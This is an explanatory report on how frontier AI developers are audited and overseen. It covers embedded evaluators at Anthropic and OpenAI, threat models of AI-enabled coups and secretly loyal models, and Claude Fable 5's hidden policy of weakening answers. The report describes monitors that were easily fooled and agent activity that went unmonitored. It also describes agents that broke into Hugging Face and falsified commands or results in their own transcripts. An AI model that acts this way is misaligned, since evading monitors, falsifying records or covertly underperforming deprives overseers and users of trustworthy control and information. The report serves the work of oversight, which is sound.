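Because the public cannot see the evidence in a confidential audit, somebody who can has to check whether auditors do their work properly. In financial auditing, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts while also earning large consulting fees from the company. The board sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them.

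Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but governments would approve its standards. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, then fine the first auditor or withdraw its accreditation if the work was poor. To make the body harder to capture, they want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, and suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members.

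They also propose an accreditation programme, with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in fields such as information security. A further qualification in training access might test whether a candidate can trace released weights back to their training runs. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work.

Neither proposal guarantees a thorough audit. Auditors may learn to satisfy the inspector's checklist while missing new ways to tamper with training, particularly if the standards change more slowly than the technology. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. In the meantime, they suggest that companies, donors and insurers pay for public assessments of auditors' work. These assessments would put some pressure on poor auditors but could not disqualify them.

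### Are there enough auditors?

In early 2026, specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute was larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field had a few dozen organizations worldwide.

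Having few clients makes it harder for an AI auditor to be independent. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor with five clients who pay equally would get 20% of its fees from each, and it would need at least seven such clients to bring each one's share below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also do other work.

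Because of the shortage, opponents of mandatory audits can also reasonably object that auditors might rush the work if every company suddenly needed an audit. Brundage and colleagues share this concern. They think the field could probably audit most companies at the lower assurance levels by drawing on academics and large professional firms, but could not immediately meet demand for audits at the highest levels.

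Companies also allow too little time for evaluations, a problem that more staff would not solve. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five for OpenAI's Astra model and received four, so it narrowed its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

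Audits of training access may be easier to staff than tests like SecureBio's, since ordinary IT auditors can do much of the work. They should also be easier to schedule, because most of the records exist months before a release.

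## Evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor who works off-site sees only the records the company sends her. She may never learn that engineers restart failed training runs by hand, or that they discuss changes in a chat channel long before anyone files a request. An embedded evaluator has a company laptop and usually a desk near the people she is assessing, so she is more likely to notice such habits. AI companies began giving evaluators this kind of access in 2026, mainly to study how AI agents behave and whether the companies would catch agents that misbehaved.

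### What presence adds to remote testing

Outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models without working inside the companies that make them. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, and for GPT-5 they tested abilities such as hacking and deception. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that such testing reveals little about how a company uses its models internally, what it permits its agents to do, or whether anyone reads the alerts from its monitoring system.

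Documents can fill some of these gaps. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR could publish only the private details the companies approved. Evaluators can also find flaws in a company's reasoning from documents alone. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey whose sample size and questions METR criticized. But an evaluator who has only the survey results cannot ask the respondents better questions.

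An evaluator who works inside the company can notice when a change to training is missing from the log. She might hear in a meeting that a training run went wrong over the weekend and that an engineer edited the reward code to save it. That afternoon she can look for the edit in the log and, if it isn't there, ask the engineer why.

Working on site can also be more secure. Remote access often requires a company to open its systems to the internet and rely on login details that an attacker might steal. On site, the company can give an evaluator a laptop that never leaves the building and a locked room to use it in. Charnock and colleagues think the main benefit of embedding is the deeper access that such controls make possible. They also expect evaluators who already know the systems and have signed the contracts to investigate an incident faster.

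Working inside the company creates risks. An evaluator will overhear things unrelated to her work, some of them valuable to rivals, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before she can join a rival. Companies also worry about lawsuits, because a court might order an evaluator to hand over what she has learned. For example, a US court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Employees may keep quiet around an evaluator or move sensitive conversations to channels she can't see. She may also grow too friendly with them over time, so colleagues from her own organization who work off site should periodically review her findings.

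Charnock and colleagues also mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such contracts might persuade nervous companies to take part, but they would let those companies hide the worst findings.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They work for the commission, not the plant. A federal rule that Charnock and colleagues cite requires the plant to give them the same access as its regular employees.

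Suppose a crew replaces a valve in the plant's cooling system. An inspector can read the work order, watch the repair and ask the night shift how the new valve has behaved. Because she is there all year, she knows how the crew normally works and can tell when something is odd. If the answers don't satisfy her, she reports to the commission, which writes the plant's rules and can order it to shut down. The plant cannot replace her with a more lenient inspector.

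An embedded evaluator could trace a change to a model's reward code in much the same way, from the request to its effect on the training run. But she is there at the company's invitation, without a commission's backing, and there is no agreed standard for who may change a model's training. She can report any fault she finds to the company and, as far as her contract allows, to the public.

An engineer with the right permissions can change a model's training from any laptop, so an evaluator will learn little about those changes by walking around the office, whereas an inspector can check a valve by looking at it. The evaluator needs access to the logs and permission settings as well as a desk in the office.

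### What to agree before an assessment starts

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a company and an evaluator have to settle in advance.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What will the evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; whether models are aligned | All three, as a minimum |
| How will they gather evidence? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
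| How long will they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish agreed tests; continuously | Continuously |
| When will they come? | When the company chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Until continuous assessment is possible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed in advance, with reasons for any refusal of access |
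| What will the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if they fail to act |

The second area in the first row, agents' permissions, comes closest to an audit of training access. Evaluators would check which data, computing power and login credentials an agent can reach, and how staff approve any increase. These checks would help with changes that agents make, but Charnock and colleagues do not extend them to the permissions of human engineers or executives, though they want later assessments to cover other subjects, such as the protection of weights. They knew of no AI company where anyone had yet assessed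 agents' permissions in this way.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because companies keep changing their internal systems. An evaluator who leaves after three weeks can't check whether a repair still works later, and a fixed end date may discourage her from pursuing something unexpected. But fixed periods are easier to plan and staff, and Charnock and colleagues accept shorter reviews where there are too few evaluators for continuous assessment.

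Unannounced visits give the company less time to hide problems, but it may struggle to arrange laptops, escorts and interviews at short notice. Surprise matters less when the evidence is hard to alter. For example, if an outsider already holds the latest hash of the training log, nobody can rewrite the older entries unnoticed, even with a month's warning. Managers could still use that month to coach the staff evaluators plan to interview.

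Charnock and colleagues would let the company redact sensitive information from the evaluator's published text, but not findings that merely embarrass it. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The company would then publish a response saying which recommendations it will adopt and how.

### The first three engagements

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks on site at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues call it the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company's internal systems. The evaluator found that some agent activity went unmonitored, including tasks that agents handed to other agents, and that simple attempts to fool the monitors worked reliably. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's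 infrastructure.

The pilot was narrow. METR's account does not mention any test of whether, or how quickly, staff reviewed the monitors' alerts. The pilot was also run only once, and a follow-up was tentatively planned.

**METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring, July and August 2026.** Each organization sent one researcher to review the monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

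They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents act with the full permissions of the staff using them. The second flaw directly affects training access because it would defeat the purpose of giving agents narrower permissions than their users.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

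**METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, July and August 2026.** In this six-day investigation, the three researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had planned two days on site, but agreed to two more visits so that the researchers could clear up questions and address gaps in earlier drafts. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries on a message board the agents had used, but could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

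Three people could not read all that, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

The transcripts were unreliable too. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing, and found that the agents had falsified commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Anyone auditing changes made by agents could have the same problem. The company should have a separate system record what an agent does to training data or code, because an agent that helps write its own record can falsify it.

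All three engagements found weaknesses, but none measured how much working inside the company helped. Measuring that would have required a second team to look for the same flaws remotely. METR's remark about the non-obvious flaw is the most direct evidence that being inside helped, but it covers only one flaw in one system, and METR has an interest in gaining more access of this kind.

### The September pledges

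Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the first pledge, committing his company to host embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. Charnock and colleagues report that he promised an external review team "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September 2026 by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

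The companies then had to negotiate terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic later became more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that companies let evaluators interview staff privately, publish in a timely way, and disclose any redactions or limits on access.

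Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic's staff can otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

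Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions within narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has set up three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
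- The second tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can dispute in public.
- METR's tier adds employee-like access.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

This is close to what Amodei promised, though Anthropic still chose its evaluator. The ban on customer data could also limit an audit of training, because the evaluator might be unable to check any part of the training set that comes from users' conversations or ratings.

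### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk to her. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

The researchers disagree about the reason. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

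Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three dismissed researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking freely.

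OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the researchers were fired for raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI does not dismiss people for that. They also repeated that OpenAI would embed outside assessors. OpenAI did not say publicly what information it accused the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

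On either account, an employee needs to know in advance what he is allowed to tell an evaluator. If the rule is in writing, the company can show that someone broke it, and an employee who is wrongly accused can defend himself.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI announced its agreements with the four outside assessors on 16 November and tied the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the terms at length.

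| Assessor | What it will examine | Duration | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months, with six staff | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, training intervention records, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs, to help OpenAI debug and align them | None reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further definition |
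| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring, if the two agree on the scope | None reported | Checkpoints, transcripts of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers |

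Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out attempts at subversion, that models have not made such attempts while working inside OpenAI, and that any reasoning behind them would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will see relevant code and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and the models' available written reasoning.

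Goodfire, by contrast, specializes in interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

### Contacts, attestation and redaction

Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. To see how they might work, suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that a manager changed the rewards during a training run without approval. Suppose also that Apollo is allowed to examine that run.

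The engineer is not on the list of employees OpenAI has approved to speak with Apollo. Apollo therefore has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with him, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can suggest people for the list, and OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others. But OpenAI would probably learn that he had come forward before he had explained anything, which might be enough to keep him silent.

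If OpenAI lets them talk, Apollo still cannot publish what the engineer said on his word alone. It has to establish the fact independently or obtain a formal attestation, a statement in which OpenAI vouches for it. The rule has a legitimate use, because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But here an attestation would require OpenAI to vouch for an account of its own manager's misconduct. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how that limited its conclusions.

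Apollo could instead look for the change in the training intervention records. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence from the published report. It has agreed not to do either merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can describe how redactions affect its conclusions, so a reader might learn that Apollo had concerns about a training run but not what happened in it.

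The other assessors have different terms. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones reports that Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand.

Neither OpenAI nor the assessors appear to have published a procedure for settling disputes, such as having an arbitrator rule on refused requests for documents. Apollo's main remedy is to complain in public. The programme also appears to have no published rules on conflicts of interest. Such rules might have covered Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

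### Is this employee-like access?

Many AI safety researchers say the four assessors examining OpenAI are too limited in what they can review. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees point out things the evaluators have missed.

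Mowshowitz adds that these are short pilots and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The three dismissed researchers think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things, and they see it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why that was necessary after the pledge.

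Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. ITPro reports that OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further embedded work.

"Employee-like" is a loose standard, because a company that practises least privilege lets most employees see very little. Apollo may well see training records that an ordinary OpenAI engineer cannot. The more useful comparison is with someone who does the same job inside the company, such as the internal risk assessor or senior alignment researcher that Charnock and colleagues use. By that measure the critics are right, because an OpenAI risk assessor would presumably not need permission each time a new colleague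 approached her.

The assessors do not claim to have everything they wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo believes a truly independent assessment requires the same access an employee has, including to records the company might prefer to hide. Despite his objections, Mowshowitz is glad the work is happening.

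### Does any of them check who can change training?

None of the announced engagements has the stated purpose of auditing who can change a model's training. Apollo's comes closest because it includes access to OpenAI's training intervention records. The published terms do not define these, but they are probably records of changes that people or automated systems made to a training run. Apollo will use them to test whether training gave models an incentive to subvert control, so an unauthorized change that created no such incentive could pass the test.

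With those records, the relevant data and the checkpoints, Apollo could do part of the fifth step in an audit of training access, which is to trace selected changes to their data and effects. For the other steps, it would also need permission settings, a list of everyone with access to training, and approval records to match against the changes. The announced terms don't mention any of these. OpenAI also limits the work to agreed models and periods, so Apollo could miss a change that an insider made outside them.

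METR may be better placed at Anthropic, because it has broader access and can publish on the company's practices without a veto. Infobae reports that Anthropic has said evaluators need enough access to learn how it trained its models. But METR has not announced a review of who can change that training. Its 5 November report, cited by NPR, was about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models.

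Either evaluator could start with a small request. Apollo could ask OpenAI who approved each intervention in the records Apollo already plans to read, and METR could ask Anthropic for the current list of accounts that can edit reward code. If either company refused, the evaluator could report the refusal.

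## Watchdogs over changes ordered by company leaders or governments

Suppose METR asks Anthropic which accounts can edit reward code and finds that every account on the list should have access. Suppose also that the log of changes is complete and that a second person approved each one. The log could still include an improper change that the chief executive ordered, since he can choose the reviewer and rewrite the approval policy. A government can get a similar result by making clear what it wants and leaving the company to approve and log the change.

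Access controls still help, because they force a leader to involve other people and record who those people were. But someone then has to ask why the leader gave the order, and must be able to keep their job if the answer is embarrassing. Internal auditors report to the board, which helps little if the leader controls it. A watchdog that the leader can neither appoint nor dismiss would be better placed to ask.

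### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the most alarming case for such oversight in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone who seizes power today needs many other people to cooperate, such as soldiers, police and officials, and enough refusals can stop him. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove that check. A very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup, including in an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

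- A head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only him. He might do this openly.
- The leaders of an AI project train its systems to be secretly loyal to them. For example, autonomous military robots might pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- A few senior people in a company or government get sole access to AI that far outperforms everyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

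Secret loyalties are especially hard to prevent when the head of the project wants them. The head of a company runs the controls that a spy would have to get past. As AI agents do more of the research, there are fewer employees who might notice such a change to the model and object.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

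Some of these safeguards work even if no auditor catches anything. If an army buys AI models from three companies, for instance, a plotter has to corrupt all three. That protection is weaker when the plotter is the government, which can ask every supplier for the same change. An audit for secret loyalties works only if the auditor is willing to find them, so it matters a lot who appoints the auditor.

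The argument depends on AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials wholesale, and on AI systems that have broad secret loyalties. The first do not yet exist, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the second. But setting up a watchdog takes years, and a leader who already had such systems would have little reason to allow one.

### Claude Fable 5

A far milder case shows how a company's leaders can change a model's behaviour without breaking any rule. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. One paragraph disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with developing frontier language models, for example with building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Users would not be able to see when this happened.

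Fable 5 passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model and told the user. For AI development, Fable 5 kept answering, but less well. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the original paragraph, which said Anthropic could modify the user's prompt, add "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or fine-tune a small set of parameters. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

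All three methods can leave the model's main weights unchanged, so an auditor who compared those weights with the approved checkpoint could have found a perfect match.

Researchers objected within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their reactions. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its top model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would widen the imbalance of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* raises a similar worry about sole access on a larger scale.

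Anthropic backed down almost immediately. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to WIRED, in which it apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic also told developers that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so making a visible one robust takes time. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with few false alarms.

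| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic made public |
|---|---|
| February | Its concern that its models could speed up other developers who lack comparable safeguards |
| 9 June | The policy, the kinds of request it covered, possible methods, the estimated share of traffic, and the fact that users would not see it |
| 10–11 June | Its decision to make the safeguard visible, an apology, and its reason for hiding it |
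| 11 June | A revised system card describing the visible version, with a note that the original had been different |

Anthropic disclosed the policy on the day it released the model, but hid each use of it from the person affected. The policy was badly judged, but the company had authorized it, and it was not a secret loyalty. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and anyone who read the system card could learn that the company was enforcing the ban this way.

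The hidden version still did some of the damage that a secret loyalty would. An engineer who got poor advice about a training pipeline could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause harm. If Fable 5 had started doing that on its own, people could easily have attributed the bad answers to the policy.

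Outsiders found the policy because Anthropic had written it down. If Anthropic had left out that paragraph, a tester who sent 1,000 requests typical of Fable 5's users would have had only about a 26% chance of triggering the safeguard at least once, assuming it affected 0.03% of requests. She would have needed about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance. A tester who asked mainly about pretraining pipelines would have triggered it much sooner, but to recognize a weakened answer she would probably have needed an unrestricted version of the model for comparison.

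A watchdog inside the company could have objected earlier, during development. Anthropic had built several prototypes, and the early ones repeatedly made the model's reasoning fail. It also interviewed its models about the safeguards at this stage, so it consulted Claude about the hidden safeguard before telling users. Neither its apology nor its explanation to developers mentions a review by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

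Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Fable 5 now passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. If the requests come from a developer's software, it refuses them and gives a reason. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusal.

### A change made under government pressure

On 12 June, the day after Anthropic revised the system card, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern.

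Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. InfoQ (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, as writing that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem, after which the government could lift the controls and Fable 5 could return.

Anthropic thought the problem was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

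The episode shows how much leverage the executive branch has. In 18 days, it got Anthropic, a leading company, to change what its model would do for users worldwide, over a problem the company considered small. Nothing suggests that the government wanted anything improper, and Anthropic told its users about the new classifier. But an official who wanted a less noticeable change, such as gentler answers about his own record, could use the same kind of leverage and ask the company not to disclose it.

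The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is an obvious choice for testing a model's cyber safeguards, but it may be less suited to judging whether a model has become too friendly to the current administration, because it works for that administration.

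### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. It oversees how the business develops and releases models, and can require extra safeguards or halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this role for it when they let OpenAI restructure in 2025. They also secured a rule that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

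The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had held up models many other times. He said nobody had pushed back.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, doubts that the committee is independent enough or has the staff to do its job. Kolter is the only nonprofit director who does not also sit on the business's board. OpenAI had agreed to have at least one more such director within a year of the restructuring, but had not named one by September 2026, about ten months in. It did add two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

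Critics also point to the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the attack followed. Outsiders do not know whether anyone had warned the committee. Either it had no warning, which made its power to intervene useless, or it had one and apparently let the evaluations continue.

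OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. In August, OpenAI announced new safeguards, slowed its training and promised to update its safety framework. These responses address the incident, but not the committee's shortage of staff or its overlap with the board of the business.

It is also unclear how much authority the committee has over training. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security". A backdoor would surely count, but the company could describe an order to make a model more favorable to one politician as a product decision, and the committee might never hear of it. The two formal delays that Kolter described concerned whole models, which are easier to notice than a new batch of fine-tuning data or an edited system prompt.

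### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has no direct say over models, but its trustees can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in 2023, the number of directors they can elect grows over time to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so the chief executive cannot appoint or dismiss them.

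An Anthropic trustee who learned that a company leader had ordered a secret change to Claude would have to work through the board. The trustees could urge the directors they had chosen to stop the leader, and replace those who refused. The threat of replacement might work against a plot, but it is poorly suited to something like the Fable 5 policy, which was over in two days. The trustees would also have to find out about the change. Anthropic agreed to notify them of certain major corporate decisions, but these are unlikely to include a fine-tuning run.

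Critics also doubt that the trust is as strong as it looks. A large enough majority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has not published its agreement with its investors, so outsiders cannot tell whether directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive.

When Anthropic announced the trust, it defended the stockholders' override as a way to correct mistakes in an experimental structure, and it made the required majority rise as the trust gains power. Correcting mistakes is a fair reason for an override in the early years, but investors could also use it because they find the trustees inconvenient. The defence also does not answer the complaint about the unpublished agreement, which Anthropic could settle by releasing the relevant clauses.

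### Who would look for loyalty to the president?

Government is one alternative to company bodies, which may be too close to the company. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, accept it as a watchdog for some threats. They argue that the executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state. The Commerce Department, the National Security Agency and military technical teams can all test for that.

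They see no such incentive when the hidden loyalty is to the executive itself. A president who benefits from a model's hidden loyalty will not want his own agencies to find it, and their evaluations are classified, so outsiders may never learn what the agencies did not test. The administration can also pressure AI companies in many ways. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading developers. The Commerce Department controls export licences for AI chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases.

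A company that expects faster approvals or a better contract could tilt its model in the government's favor without being asked, just as firms in other regulated industries learn to anticipate what their regulators want. The logs would then contain no government order, because the government never gave one.

The stakes are high because officials use these models for ordinary work. Under agreements signed in August 2025, federal agencies can use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Congressional staff mostly use the same products as the public. When staffers ask a model for policy options, a slight bias in how it orders them could influence thousands of memos. In military use, a model trained to favour one person might fail to flag intelligence that incriminates them.

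Dillingham and colleagues therefore want Congress to set up its own technical team, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until it lost its funding in 1995. The team would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, including commercial ones. It would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until the team exists, they want independent researchers to test the commercial versions.

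The incentive argument is persuasive, but the proposed powers look too weak. Dillingham and colleagues cite the auditing game in which the team with only chat access failed, yet they propose a right to test models and don't mention access to training data or approval records. Their congressional team could be limited in the same way.

A watchdog would know whom to suspect, which Lamerton and Roger's auditor at first did not. It could test for loyalty to the president and a few dozen senior officials. But questioning a model can miss a loyalty even when the auditor asks about the right person, so Dillingham and colleagues go too far when they suggest that a company could credibly promise that auditors would detect any hidden objective. Tests of commercial models would also miss changes made only to a version built for a government agency.

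### Five watchdogs compared

The table compares the two company bodies with three alternatives. Its example of an independent private body is METR, which has access to Anthropic. The independent verification organizations that California law provides for would be another example. The congressional team is only a proposal.

| Watchdog | Who appoints it | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can remove it |
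|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Safety and security practices; the details are not public | A model's release | The nonprofit's board, which overlaps almost entirely with that of the business |
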